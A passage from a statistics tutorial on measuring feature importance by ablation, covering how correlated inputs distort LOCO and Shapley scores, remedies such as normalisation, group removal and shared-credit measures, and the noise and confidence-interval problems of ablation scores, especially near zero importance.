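Verdinelli and Wasserman also object to the axioms that single out Shapley's formula. Most subsets of the inputs make poor models, and they see no clear reason why an input's performance in those models should count, or why importance should add up to a fixed total when inputs interact. Shapley values also take much more computation than ordinary ablation. With 20 inputs there are more than a million subsets, each needing its own fit, while ablation needs 21 fits on each training set. Analysts usually sample subsets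 instead, but Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result by Williamson and Feng that the number of sampled subsets must grow in proportion to the number of rows.

Because Shapley values must sum to a fixed total, the ranking also depends on how many versions of an input the analyst collects. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three independent yes-or-no inputs and an outcome that is "yes" when the first input and at least one of the other two are "yes". With performance measured by mutual information, the Shapley values are 0.65 for the first input and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three copies of the first input lowers its value to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18, so those two rank highest. For the same reason, a scientist who measured many proteins related to a suspected biological mechanism would find each protein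 less important. Ablation does even worse in the three-input example, where the copies reduce the first input's score from 0.75 to zero.

### Correcting for the correlation

A more direct remedy is to divide the population importance by the unique variation. In a linear model this gives βⱼ², whatever the correlation. A gets 0.39/0.0975 = 4, B gets 0 and C gets 1, so the inputs are now ranked by the size of their effects. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend this normalised LOCO over both Shapley values and the ordinary score. The method requires fitting one more model for each input, to predict it from the others. Squared coefficients depend on units, so an analyst should put the inputs on a common scale before comparing them.

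Normalisation corrects the quantity being estimated, but it doesn't remove error from the estimate. Dividing by 0.0975 makes any error in the ablation score about ten times as large, and it cannot change the score's sign. In the example with 100 rows, the correlated input's normalised score would average about −0.05 even if the analyst knew its unique variation exactly, while the true value is +0.09. For an exact copy of another input, the normalised score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Normalisation also does not remove the effect of dependence when the conditional mean is nonlinear. In the example where X varied only when Z was 1, the unique variation of X is 1, so its normalised score stays at 1 instead of falling to 1/2.

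Decorrelated LOCO completely removes the dependence between an input and the others. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) defines it as the importance the input would have if it were independent of the other inputs, with the outcome's conditional mean, the input's distribution and the other inputs' joint distribution unchanged. To estimate it, the analyst combines the input's value from each row with the other inputs' values from each of the remaining rows, computes the full model's prediction for each combination, and measures how much the predictions change with the input. A later version divides the result by the input's variance, so that it equals βⱼ² in a linear model.

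Many of these combinations never occur in the data. A and B differ by more than 1 in about 0.16% of real cases, but in 48% of cases where A comes from one row and B from another. The model therefore has almost no data to go on for nearly half of its predictions. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue against ordinary shuffling for the same reason in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. A linear regression could extrapolate correctly here because the true relationship is linear, but a random forest would have no assumption of linearity to guide it.

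Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive to small errors in the fitted model. Its bias is proportional to the size of those errors, whereas the bias of ordinary LOCO is proportional to their square if the conditional mean is smooth enough. In theory this bias can be corrected, but the correction requires estimating how common each combination of input values is, and it becomes unstable when the inputs are strongly correlated, which is when an analyst would most want to use it.

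They suggest two ways to make the estimate easier. The first is to assume that the input of interest has a constant linear effect, while the other inputs can affect the outcome in any way. The decorrelated importance is then the squared coefficient times the input's variance, which an analyst can estimate without predicting for unrealistic combinations. But the result depends on the assumption, which is used in place of the missing data. The second is to discard every input whose correlation with the input of interest is above some limit, such as 0.5, before computing the ablation score. This works for A, which gets a score of 4. But computing B's score this way means discarding A, so B gets 3.61 for an effect that belongs to A.

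Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and co-authors proposed in 2024, change how credit is divided among correlated inputs. For two inputs, the method takes the loss from removing both and divides it in proportion to their separate ablation scores. In a linear model with equal input variances, correlation shrinks both scores by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the proportion. B's score is zero, so A gets the whole 4. With more inputs, the method averages over all orders of entry, as Shapley values do, but weights the orders unequally. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) compares the two methods on the outcome X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. X₃ gets 20% of the total under Shapley values and 0.00005% under proportional marginal effects.

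Herin and co-authors designed their method for computer models without noise, where an irrelevant input has a score of exactly zero. In noisy data, its estimated score can be positive or negative. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the inputs that appear to have an effect, then divide the credit among only those. This also reduces the computation. If the first step keeps five of 20 inputs, the second involves 32 subsets instead of more than a million. The result depends on selecting the right inputs. If the first step kept B and discarded A, B would be credited with 3.61.

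### Removing inputs together

An analyst can remove correlated inputs as a group instead of changing the formula. Removing A and B together gives a score of 4, which correctly shows that the pair matters more than C. Group removal also works better in small samples. In the example with 100 rows and 20 inputs, removing the correlated input with a coefficient of 0.3 on its own had an expected score of −0.005. If its close partner has no effect of its own, removing both has an expected score of +0.079.

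If the groups are not obvious, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building them step by step. The analyst starts with one input, adds the input most correlated with it, and continues until the group contains every input, computing the loss from removing the whole group at each step. Starting from A, the loss is 0.39 for A alone, 4 after adding B, and 5 after adding C. The jump from 0.39 to 4 shows that B was compensating for the missing A when only A was removed. With ideal predictors, these losses cannot fall as the group grows.

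Starting from B, the losses are 0, 4 and 5. They are the same as the losses for A from the second step on, so the procedure identifies a pair that matters but not which member has the effect.

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, turn the comparison between separate and joint removal into a score for each pair of inputs:

interaction LOCO = loss without j + loss without k − loss without both

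For A and B this is 0.39 + 0 − 4 = −3.61. A strongly negative value indicates that two inputs carry the same useful information, and a positive value indicates an interaction. When the outcome depended on whether two fair coins matched, removing one or both raises the error by 1/4, so the score is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = +1/4. A and C, which are independent and have separate effects, score zero. In a simulated linear model, this score identified pairs of important, correlated inputs more consistently than ordinary ablation did.

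The score can be near zero for two inputs that are correlated and also interact, because the contributions of the correlation and the interaction cancel. Like group removal, it also cannot show that A has an effect and B does not. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, so the direct method takes 211 fits. Little and colleagues reduce the computation by training thousands of small models on random selections of rows and inputs. They estimate the loss without a given pair by averaging the predictions of the small models trained without either input, which requires no further training.

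### Giving credit for shared information

Some researchers want B to have a high score. Catav and colleagues distinguish an engineer, who wants to know which inputs a particular model uses, from a scientist, who wants to know which inputs are informative about a disease. If two genes carry the same information about the disease, the scientist should regard them as equally important, even if a model needs only one.

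They propose three axioms for the scientist's purpose. An input's importance must be at least as large as its ablation score. Removing other inputs from the list must never raise that importance. The measure must also be the smallest that meets these two conditions. They prove that the only measure satisfying all three axioms is the largest gain that the input produces when added to any subset of the others. Adding exact copies of an input cannot reduce this gain. In the example with three yes-or-no inputs, the first gets 0.75 and the other two get 0.25 each, however many copies the analyst adds.

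For the outcome 2A + C + noise, A scores 4, B scores 3.61 despite having no effect, and C scores 1. An input with no effect will always score highly on this measure if it is a good substitute for one that has an effect. The proof also assumes that extra inputs never reduce performance, which is true of ideal predictors but not of fitted ones. With fitted models, choosing the largest of many noisy gains tends to overstate importance.

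Disentangled feature importance has a similar purpose. Du and colleagues first convert the inputs into the same number of independent variables. They compute the population importance of each variable, which correlation cannot distort, and then assign that importance back to the original inputs according to how strongly each input varies with the variable. The method does not require refitting the model for each input. For normal inputs and a linear outcome, it reproduces a division of R² that Genizi published in 1993. In the example, it gives 2.195 to A, 1.805 to B and 1 to C, the same as the Shapley values.

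Analysts can convert correlated inputs into independent ones in many ways, and the choice affects the result. Suppose A and B are identical, and the outcome is still 2A + C + noise. If one independent variable equals A and the other is unrelated noise, as in Du and colleagues' treatment of duplicates, A and B each get a value of 4. Genizi's formula, which spreads A and B evenly over two independent variables, gives A and B a value of 2 each. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a family of measures, and that an analyst has to choose one conversion and report it. They also warn that a high value does not mean an input is indispensable.

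### When a low score is correct

With ideal predictors, the measures give the three inputs these values when A and B have a correlation of 0.95:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation score | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised LOCO | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2.195 | 1.805 | 1 |
| Disentangled importance (linear formula) | 2.195 | 1.805 | 1 |
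| Largest gain over all subsets | 4 | 3.61 | 1 |

Much of the disagreement is about what importance should mean. B should have a value of zero if importance means affecting the outcome, and a high value if it means containing information about the outcome. Ablation measures only what an input adds to the others. If B is already in a database and A requires an expensive test, the test reduces the mean squared error by 0.39, so a value of 4 would greatly exaggerate its usefulness. Du and colleagues, who developed an alternative, agree that ablation suits decisions about which inputs to collect or keep.

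A score of zero is correct for an exact duplicate, since dropping that input alone loses nothing. But if A and B were identical, both would score zero, so dropping every input with a zero score would raise the mean squared error by 4. The scores of the remaining inputs change after each removal. At a correlation of 0.95, dropping B raises the score of A from 0.39 to 4, and dropping A raises the score of B from 0 to 3.61. An analyst shortening a list of inputs should therefore remove them one at a time and recompute the scores after each removal, or measure the loss from removing all the candidates together.

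## How much of a measured difference is noise

The values for A, B and C above are exact population values. In practice an analyst has only estimates, which would change with a new sample and sometimes change when the same code runs again. This variation comes from the choice of test rows, the choice of training rows, randomness in fitting and tuning each model, and reporting the largest of many scores. A standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples) that covers only the choice of test rows can be far too small.

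### Test rows

The full and reduced models predict the same rows, so the analyst can subtract their losses row by row. Write dᵢ for the reduced model's loss on row i minus the full model's. The ablation score is the average of the dᵢ over n test rows, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The variance of a single difference is

Var(d) = Var(reduced loss) + Var(full loss) − 2 Cov(reduced loss, full loss)

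The covariance is usually large because rows that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. An analyst who computes each model's standard error separately and then combines the two leaves out the covariance.

Suppose the full model classifies 85% of 2,000 items correctly and the reduced model 84%, and exactly one of them is right on 8% of the items. The full model alone is then right on 90 items, and the reduced model alone on 70. Each dᵢ is 1, −1 or 0, so the average of its square is 0.08 and its variance is 0.08 − 0.01² = 0.0799. The standard error is √(0.0799/2,000) = 0.0063. Ignoring the covariance between the two models' results would give a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.2619 and a standard error of 0.0114.

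The difference of 0.01 is therefore 1.6 standard errors with pairing and 0.9 without. To reach two standard errors at the same rates, the analyst would need about 3,200 items with pairing and 10,500 without. The paired standard error depends on how often the models disagree, which the two accuracies alone do not determine. If the models disagreed on only 2% of the items, the standard error would be 0.0032 and the same difference would be 3.2 standard errors.

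Pairing can help even more under squared error. As before, the reduced model's error on a row is the full model's error, e, plus the gap between the two predictions, g. When the squared errors are subtracted, the e² term that makes up most of each model's loss cancels, leaving d = g² + 2eg. With ideal predictors, a normally distributed gap, normal noise of variance 1 and a population importance of 0.01, the standard error on 2,000 test rows is 0.0045 with pairing and 0.045 without.

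*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) compares a language model's predictions of survey answers with those of models trained on survey data. It offers the unpaired formula as a simpler, conservative alternative to computing the covariance. An analyst running an ablation has little reason to use that formula, since they already have both losses for every row.

Dividing by √n is correct only if the items are independent. If the 2,000 items are ten questions about each of 200 documents, the analyst should average the dᵢ within each document and compute the standard error from the 200 averages.

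### Training rows

The paired standard error treats the two fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that new training rows would cause. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) made this criticism of most of the significance tests then used to compare learning algorithms.

The paired standard error can seriously understate the noise because it omits variation across training samples. In the least-squares example with 100 training rows, 20 inputs and a noise variance of 1, a useless input has an expected score of −0.016. Its score has a standard deviation of about 0.026 across training samples, even with unlimited test rows, while the paired standard error with 2,000 test rows would be only about 0.006.

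Cross-fitting produces K scores from K training sets, but the folds are not independent, so dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √K does not give a correct standard error. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their rows, and with ten folds, they share eight ninths. Each fold's test rows are also in the training sets of all the other folds.

Suppose each fold score has variance v and any two have correlation ρ. Then

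true variance of the average = v(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

average value of the usual estimate = v(1 − ρ)/K

With ten folds, the true variance is 2.1 times the estimate if the correlation is 0.1, and 5.3 times if it is 0.3. The spread of the fold scores does not show this correlation, because an error common to all the folds moves every score by the same amount.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data. In numerical experiments, they also found that naive estimators can grossly underestimate this variance. Estimators can still work under additional assumptions. The usual one is stability, which means that replacing one training row barely changes the fitted model's predictions. Bayle and co-authors (2020) published a central limit theorem showing that cross-validated error is approximately normal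 under a stability condition. The analyst can then compute a standard error from the individual rows instead of the fold averages.

For an ablation score, the difference between the two models' losses must be stable relative to its own variation, and the stability of each model by itself does not guarantee this. The condition is stricter when the models are similar, because most of the variation in their losses cancels and even a small instability is then large by comparison. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) proves that comparisons involving the lasso fail this condition, even in a linear model with well-behaved data. The resulting confidence intervals were misleading because the estimated variance was well below the true one. The paper leaves open whether failing the condition always makes the intervals invalid.

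Gao and colleagues avoid overlapping training sets altogether. They divide n rows into B blocks of N rows each, train on one block at a time, and evaluate each model on all the other rows. For large n, the variance of the average error is approximately

V_train/B + V_test/n + 2C/B

V_train is the variance of a fitted model's true error across training samples of N rows. V_test is the variance, across test rows, of each row's loss averaged over training samples. The covariance C appears because every row belongs to one training block and to the test sets of all the other blocks. The blocks share no rows, so the spread between them provides an estimate of V_train, and the theory requires no stability condition.

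The same approach should work for the difference between a full and a reduced model's losses, but the training sets are small. With 2,000 rows and ten blocks, each model trains on 200 rows, compared with 1,800 in ten-fold cross-fitting, so the result measures how much the procedure's loss increases without the input when it trains on 200 rows.

### Random seeds and tuning

Many training procedures use random numbers, for example to set a neural network's starting weights or to choose the rows for each tree in a random forest. The seed determines these numbers, so fitting the same model to the same rows with two different seeds can give different predictions. Part of an ablation score may therefore come from the difference in seeds.

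Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, removed components of a neural network's training procedure instead of inputs, but seed noise affects both kinds of ablation in the same way. One component was a penalty for representing two corrupted copies of a row differently. When pretraining, which does not use the outcomes, was run with one seed, removing this penalty seemed to improve AUC across four data sets.

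Mazrouei then ran the pretraining with three seeds. The average effect over the four data sets ranged from −0.0004 to +0.0064 depending on the seed, with an overall mean of +0.0031. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, was 0.625. The standard deviation of the full model's AUC between seeds ranged from 0.004 to 0.015 depending on the data set, so it was larger than the overall mean effect on every data set. This does not prove that the penalty is useless, because with only four data sets the test cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, however large the effect.

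If the score of one fit has a standard deviation of τ between seeds, the difference between two independent fits has a standard deviation of τ√2. Averaging over r seeds for each model reduces this to τ√(2/r). With τ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.014 with one seed per model and 0.005 with eight. For 20 inputs, eight seeds for each of the 21 models means 168 fits on each training set, or 840 with five folds. Using the same seed for both models usually doesn't help, because removing a column changes how the procedure uses its random numbers.

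It makes sense to run extra seeds for the full model first, because its loss enters every score. If a lucky seed lowers that loss by 0.01, all 20 scores rise by 0.01. The ranking stays the same, but useless inputs may appear to matter.

Tuning adds noise in a similar way. When an analyst retunes each reduced model, small chance differences in a finite validation sample can determine which of several almost equally good settings is chosen. Reusing the full model's settings, as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did, removes this noise but may put the reduced models at a disadvantage.

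### Cheaper ways to average over refits

Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, replace separate refits with an ensemble of small models whose predictions they average, as Little and colleagues did for pairs of inputs. Each model trains on a minipatch, a random subset of the rows and inputs. For each row, the method computes two averages:

- the average prediction of all the models trained without that row
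- the average prediction of the models trained without that row and without the input in question

The difference in loss between the two is that row's dᵢ. Every row serves for both training and testing.

Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, tested this method with 18,000 minipatches, each containing 69 of 200 rows and 15 of 50 inputs. On average, about 11,800 of the small models omit a given row, and about 8,300 omit both that row and a given input. Averaging over so many fits removes most of the seed noise but not the effect of an unusual training sample, since all the minipatches come from the same 200 rows. Gan and colleagues report that the importance being estimated can be nearly independent of the training sample when the minipatches are small, for example when the number of rows in each is the square root of the total. But with 10,000 rows, each model would then train on only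 100.

The main drawback is that the score describes the ensemble, and it depends on the minipatch size and the type of small model. The ensemble may also predict poorly when only a few of many inputs are informative. In Cheng and Zheng's setting with 500 inputs, only five affect the outcome and each minipatch contains 24 inputs, so about 78% of the minipatches contain none of the five. Each informative input contributes to few of the small models, so its score is also low.

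Their remedy uses a sampling scheme from *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026). After each round of training, the algorithm raises the sampling probability of inputs with high scores, up to a limit. After five rounds, the ensemble predicted better than one trained on uniformly sampled minipatches and better than models trained on only part of the data. In many settings it also beat the same type of model trained on all the rows.

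The reduced ensemble keeps the sampling probabilities the algorithm learned with the input available. If the algorithm ran again without the input, it might sample a close substitute more often and recover some of the lost accuracy. Cheng and Zheng prefer to keep the probabilities because this isolates the input's contribution to the ensemble they already have. This approach is suitable for explaining the ensemble, but not for deciding whether to collect the input.

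Lazy training is a shortcut for neural networks, where a single refit may be expensive. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) replaces retraining with these steps:

1. Set the input to its mean in every row, and compute the full network's predictions.
2. Compute the gradients, which measure how much each prediction would change with a small change in each of the network's weights.
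3. Use ridge regression on the gradients to find the weight changes that best correct the remaining errors, choosing the penalty by cross-validation.
4. Apply these changes and compute the loss on held-out rows.

Without steps 2 and 3, this would be ordinary masking. The correction lets the network compensate for the missing input, but only through small changes to its weights. If a real refit would use the other inputs very differently, lazy training will miss that solution and tend to overstate the missing input's importance. Lazy training also starts from a single trained network, so it avoids the noise of a new seed for each input, but every score still depends on the full network's seed.

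Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend the method to yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression. They point out that the 2022 analysis limits the approximation error only to the order of 1/√n, the same order as the sampling noise, so the approximation could distort a score as much as the noise does, even in large samples. They show that the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, but under assumptions that are hard to reconcile. One is that the number of weights grows more slowly than √n/log n, which is about 11 for 10,000 rows and 72 for a million. Another concerns the gradients, and they justify it partly with results for networks that have far more weights than necessary. They could not prove that this assumption holds for trained networks, but checked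 it in simulations.

### The largest of many scores

The highest score in a table tends to be too high, even if each score is unbiased, because an input is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its score (the "winner's curse"). Suppose 20 inputs are all useless, and their scores are independent and normally distributed around zero with the standard error of 0.0063 from the earlier example. The largest score will be 0.012 on average, and the chance that at least one exceeds 0.01 is about 70%. A difference of 0.01 is therefore much weaker evidence for the highest-scoring of 20 inputs than for one input chosen in advance.

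The largest estimate is also biased upward when inputs have real effects. If two inputs both have a true score of 0.01, the larger of their two estimates averages 0.0136. The bias is small when one input's true score is far above the others, because that input then has the largest estimate in almost every sample.

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose the top inputs on one half of the data and estimate their scores on the other. Each step then has fewer rows, so the analyst is more likely to choose the wrong inputs. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses all the data for both steps, with feature importance as one of three applications.

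One method selects inputs partly at random, favoring those with higher scores. To choose three of 20 inputs, for example, it adds up the scores in each of the 1,140 possible sets of three and draws one set, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the total. The analyst controls the randomness by limiting how far, on average, the chosen set's total may fall below the highest total. Because the selection probabilities are known, the analyst can calculate how likely the same selection would have been if a chosen input's score had been higher or lower. The method uses these probabilities to correct the score's normal distribution, and computes the confidence interval from the corrected distribution.

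The resulting intervals have conditional coverage. If age is among the winners, the 95% interval for age contains its true importance in 95% of the samples in which the method selects that same set of winners. Other methods guarantee only marginal coverage, which is averaged over whichever inputs win, so their intervals can be wrong more often for a particular winner.

In simulations of feature importance, Bakshi and colleagues selected the top three inputs by the drop in R². Their intervals reached the intended 95% marginal coverage, and the selection was almost as good as taking the three highest scores. An older method with conditional coverage produced intervals that were 254% longer when the third and fourth inputs had similar true importance, and 134% longer when they were well separated.

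The evidence for feature importance is less complete than for their other examples. They did not report conditional coverage in these simulations. Their proof covers models fitted on a separate sample, although they say it extends to cross-fitting. Their formula for feature importance also treats the scores of different inputs as uncorrelated, which is unlikely when the inputs are correlated. The general method can handle correlated scores, but the analyst would have to estimate the correlations.

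Correcting the top scores does not ensure that the right inputs are at the top. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) introduces a method for this, RAMPART, and proves that it finds the top k inputs in the correct order with high probability under mild conditions.

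## Confidence intervals for the loss in performance, and why they fail near zero

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For an ablation score, the true value can be either the loss in performance between two particular fitted models or the population importance. Lei and colleagues give intervals for the fitted models that require almost no assumptions. Williamson and colleagues give intervals for population importance that require the fitted models to approach the ideal ones quickly as the sample grows. The usual version of the intervals for population importance fails when that importance is zero.

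### Intervals for the fitted models

Lei and colleagues fit the full and reduced models, then treat both as fixed. Each held-out row gives one difference in absolute error between the two models, and these differences are independent draws from a single distribution. Estimating that distribution's mean or median is a standard problem, regardless of how many inputs the models have or how badly they predict.

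The 95% interval for the mean difference extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. It is approximate and requires the differences to have a finite variance. The interval for the median is valid in samples of any size. Suppose the reduced model does worse on 62 of 100 held-out rows. If the median difference were zero, the model would be equally likely to do better or worse on any row, and the probability of it doing worse on 62 or more would be about 1%. The sign test, which uses only the signs of the differences, therefore rejects a median of zero. To get an interval, the analyst sorts the 100 differences and takes the range from the 40th to the 61st, which contains the true median 96.5% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, but it assumes their distribution is symmetric.

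The median can miss inputs that matter in only a few cases. If a blood test greatly improves predictions for 10% of patients and changes little for the rest, the median difference is close to zero although the mean may be large. The median is also useless for classification accuracy, where most differences are exactly zero because the two models usually agree.

Lei and colleagues also construct intervals for single rows. They start with a prediction interval that contains a new row's outcome with, say, 90% probability, and compute the difference in error between the reduced and full models for every outcome inside it. Suppose the full model predicts 10, the reduced model predicts 12, and the prediction interval runs from 8 to 10.5. For any outcome in that interval, the reduced model's error is larger by between 1 and 2, so leaving out the input makes the prediction for this row worse. The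 intervals for all the inputs hold at once with 90% probability, because they all hold whenever the outcome lies in the prediction interval. An analyst who computes intervals for the mean or median difference in error for several inputs has to widen each one to get the same joint coverage. In their demonstration with 17 selected inputs, Lei and colleagues allowed each interval an error rate of 0.1/17 to get 90% coverage for all 17.

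Cheng and Zheng's interval for minipatch ensembles also concerns a particular predictor, the average ensemble that their algorithm would produce from the data. Proving its validity was harder than for ordinary minipatches because the algorithm learns its sampling probabilities from all the rows, so even the small models that leave out a row depend indirectly on that row. Their proof assumes bounded outcomes and predictions, and allows larger minipatches when the small models are more stable.

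### Intervals for population importance

Williamson and colleagues estimate the performance of the ideal full predictor and that of the ideal reduced predictor, then subtract. The same analysis applies to both. Write f\* for the ideal predictor, f̂ for the fitted one, V for performance in the population and Vₙ for performance on the evaluation rows. The error in the estimated performance has three parts:

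Vₙ(f̂) − V(f\*) = [Vₙ(f\*) − V(f\*)] + [V(f̂) − V(f\*)] + r

The first bracket is the error from evaluating the ideal predictor on a finite sample. The second is the performance lost because the fitted model is not ideal. The remainder r is the sampling error of the fitted model minus that of the ideal predictor.

For example, suppose the ideal predictor has a mean squared error of 1.00 in the population and 1.03 on the evaluation rows, while the fitted model has 1.05 and 1.09. The estimate of 1.09 is 0.09 above the target of 1.00. Sampling noise in the ideal predictor's error contributes 0.03, and imperfect fitting contributes 0.05. The remaining 0.01 is the difference between the two predictors' sampling errors, 0.04 − 0.03.

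The first part is an average over independent rows, so it is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An ordinary standard error measures it correctly. The interval is valid if the other two parts are negligible by comparison.

The fitting error is small because f\* is the best predictor. Near the best predictor, a small error in the fitted model has no first-order effect on performance, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill barely changes height. The simple difference in performance therefore doesn't need debiasing, the explicit correction that removes a first-order error from many other quantities analysts estimate with machine learning.

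This advantage depends on which formula the analyst uses. Population importance also equals the mean squared gap between the two ideal predictions, but that formula is more sensitive to fitting errors. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₁ has an importance of 4. If the full model estimates the coefficient of X₁ as 1.9 but is otherwise perfect, the difference in errors is 5 − 1.01 = 3.99, while the mean squared gap is 1.9² = 3.61. Verdinelli and Wasserman pointed out in 2021 that using the difference in errors makes a correction unnecessary, but the cross-fitting steps in their 2023 paper average the squared gaps, which brings the first-order error back.

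Cross-fitting controls the remainder, r. If an analyst trains and evaluates a model on the same rows, r can be large unless they limit the model's complexity. *MATCH* (2026), which tests hypotheses by comparing the losses of two models, warns that the more flexible model may then appear better even when the additional input is useless. With separate rows, the fitted model is fixed before evaluation, so r is zero on average and its spread shrinks as f̂ approaches f\*. Cross-fitting does not reduce the fitting error, which is the same whichever rows are used for evaluation.

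For squared error, the analyst computes the ablation score by K-fold cross-fitting and then builds the interval in three steps:

1. Within each fold, compute the variance of the row-by-row differences in squared error.
2. Average the K variances to get τ².
3. Report the score plus or minus 1.96τ/√n, where n is the total number of rows.

This standard error is the paired one. If the analyst reports the drop in R² instead, the variance of the outcome is also an estimate, and the standard error must allow for that. The influence function does this. An estimator's influence function gives each row's contribution to the estimation error, to first order, so the error is approximately the average of these contributions and their variance determines the standard error. For the drop in R², Bakshi and colleagues give the contribution of a row as

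[g² + 2eg − ψ(Y − mean of Y)²] / Var(Y)

where ψ is the input's true drop in R², e is the ideal full predictor's error on the row, and g is the gap between the two ideal predictions.

### What the conditions demand

The fitting error must shrink faster than the standard error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). Under squared error, the fitting error is the square of the typical gap between fitted and ideal predictions, so the gap must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) for both the full and the reduced model. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) still lists the same requirement.

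The condition is easier to meet than it looks when the relationship is simple. A correct linear model with a fixed number of inputs converges at the rate n^(−1/2). If the conditional mean is a sum of smooth curves, one for each input, a model with that structure can reach n^(−2/5).

Without such structure, the requirement is hard to meet. Verdinelli and Wasserman give the best achievable rate as n^(−τ/(2τ + d)) for a conditional mean with d inputs and smoothness τ. Smoothness here is roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated. The rate is fast enough only if τ is greater than d/2. A function that can be differentiated twice meets this condition with up to three inputs, but a function of 20 inputs would need more than ten derivatives.

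With 20 inputs and two derivatives, the typical gap shrinks like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many rows. The squared gap shrinks like n^(−1/6), while the standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2). A thousand times more data would therefore make the squared gap ten times larger relative to the standard error, and coverage could get worse as the sample grows. These are worst-case rates, and the squared gaps of the full and reduced models partly cancel, but an analyst cannot confirm from the data that the remaining bias is small enough.

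If the condition fails, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest reading the result as a "variability interval", which covers the average score the procedure would produce over repeated samples. This average is a legitimate target, but it describes the training procedure rather than the population.

Confidence intervals for classification accuracy and AUC require more conditions than those for R². For accuracy, Williamson and colleagues require that few cases have a true probability close to one half, where a tiny error in the fitted probability can change the predicted class. The fitted probabilities must also be accurate everywhere, not just on average. A study of a language model's refusals might violate the first condition if many prompts are borderline.

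### Why the interval fails at zero

If the input is useless, the ideal full and reduced predictors are identical. Then g is zero on every row and ψ is zero, so every term of the influence function is zero. The part of the error that the standard error was meant to measure is therefore zero.

The standard error becomes unreliable gradually as importance falls. With ideal predictors, 2,000 evaluation rows, a noise variance of 1 and a normally distributed gap, the standard error is 0.055 for an importance of 1, 0.014 for 0.1, 0.0045 for 0.01 and 0.0014 for 0.001. It is zero when importance is zero. With fitted models, the score at zero importance consists of the difference between their fitting errors plus the remainders, which were negligible for a strong input. These terms do not generally follow a normal distribution.

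Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate the problem with the square of a mean, estimated by squaring the sample average. Population importance in a linear model is also a square, the squared coefficient times the unique variation. The usual formula gives the squared average a standard error of twice the absolute sample average times the average's own standard error. For normal data with known variance, the coverage of the resulting 95% interval can be calculated exactly:

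| True mean, in standard errors of the average | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 86% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 95% |

When the true loss in performance is exactly zero, the interval contains it more often than intended, and a test based on the interval would almost never detect a weak effect. When the true loss is slightly above zero, the interval misses it nearly three times as often as it should. Collecting more rows only shifts the problem to smaller effects.

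Confidence intervals can perform worse when the ablation models are fitted, because the score and its standard error both shrink towards zero when the input is useless, and the interval's coverage depends on which shrinks faster. Williamson and colleagues conclude that a test's false positive rate may be uncontrolled or may tend to zero, depending on the fitting procedure. Permutation importance, which shuffles the input, has the same problem. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Chamma, Engemann and Thirion that an ordinary t-test on permutation importance produces too many false positives, particularly when inputs are highly correlated, and attributes this to the vanishing influence function.

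This is a serious limitation because most users first want to know whether an input matters at all. The intervals of Lei and colleagues avoid the degeneracy, since two fitted models rarely make identical predictions, but they test a different hypothesis, which concerns only one pair of fitted models. Removing a useless input can produce a non-zero loss in performance for that pair, so an interval that excludes zero can be correct for the pair without showing that the input carries any information.

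### Estimating the two performances on separate rows

Williamson and colleagues fix the test by evaluating the full and reduced models on different rows. The sampling errors in the two performance estimates then come from separate rows and can't cancel, so the estimated difference is approximately normal even when the true importance is zero. With six folds, their algorithm evaluates the full model on three and the reduced model on the other three. It trains each model on the five folds not used to evaluate it, so the method reduces the number of evaluation rows without reducing the training set much. The fix fails only in extreme cases, such as when all the inputs together have no predictive value.

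The price is a much larger standard error. In the earlier example, the full model classified 85% of 2,000 items correctly and the reduced model 84%, and the paired standard error was 0.0063. With 1,000 items for each model, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.0162

Without the pairing, the standard error rises from 0.0063 to 0.0114, and halving the number of items for each model raises it to 0.0162. Getting it back to 0.0063 would require about 13,100 items. If the true difference is 0.01, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it 15% of the time, compared with 47% if the paired standard error were valid.

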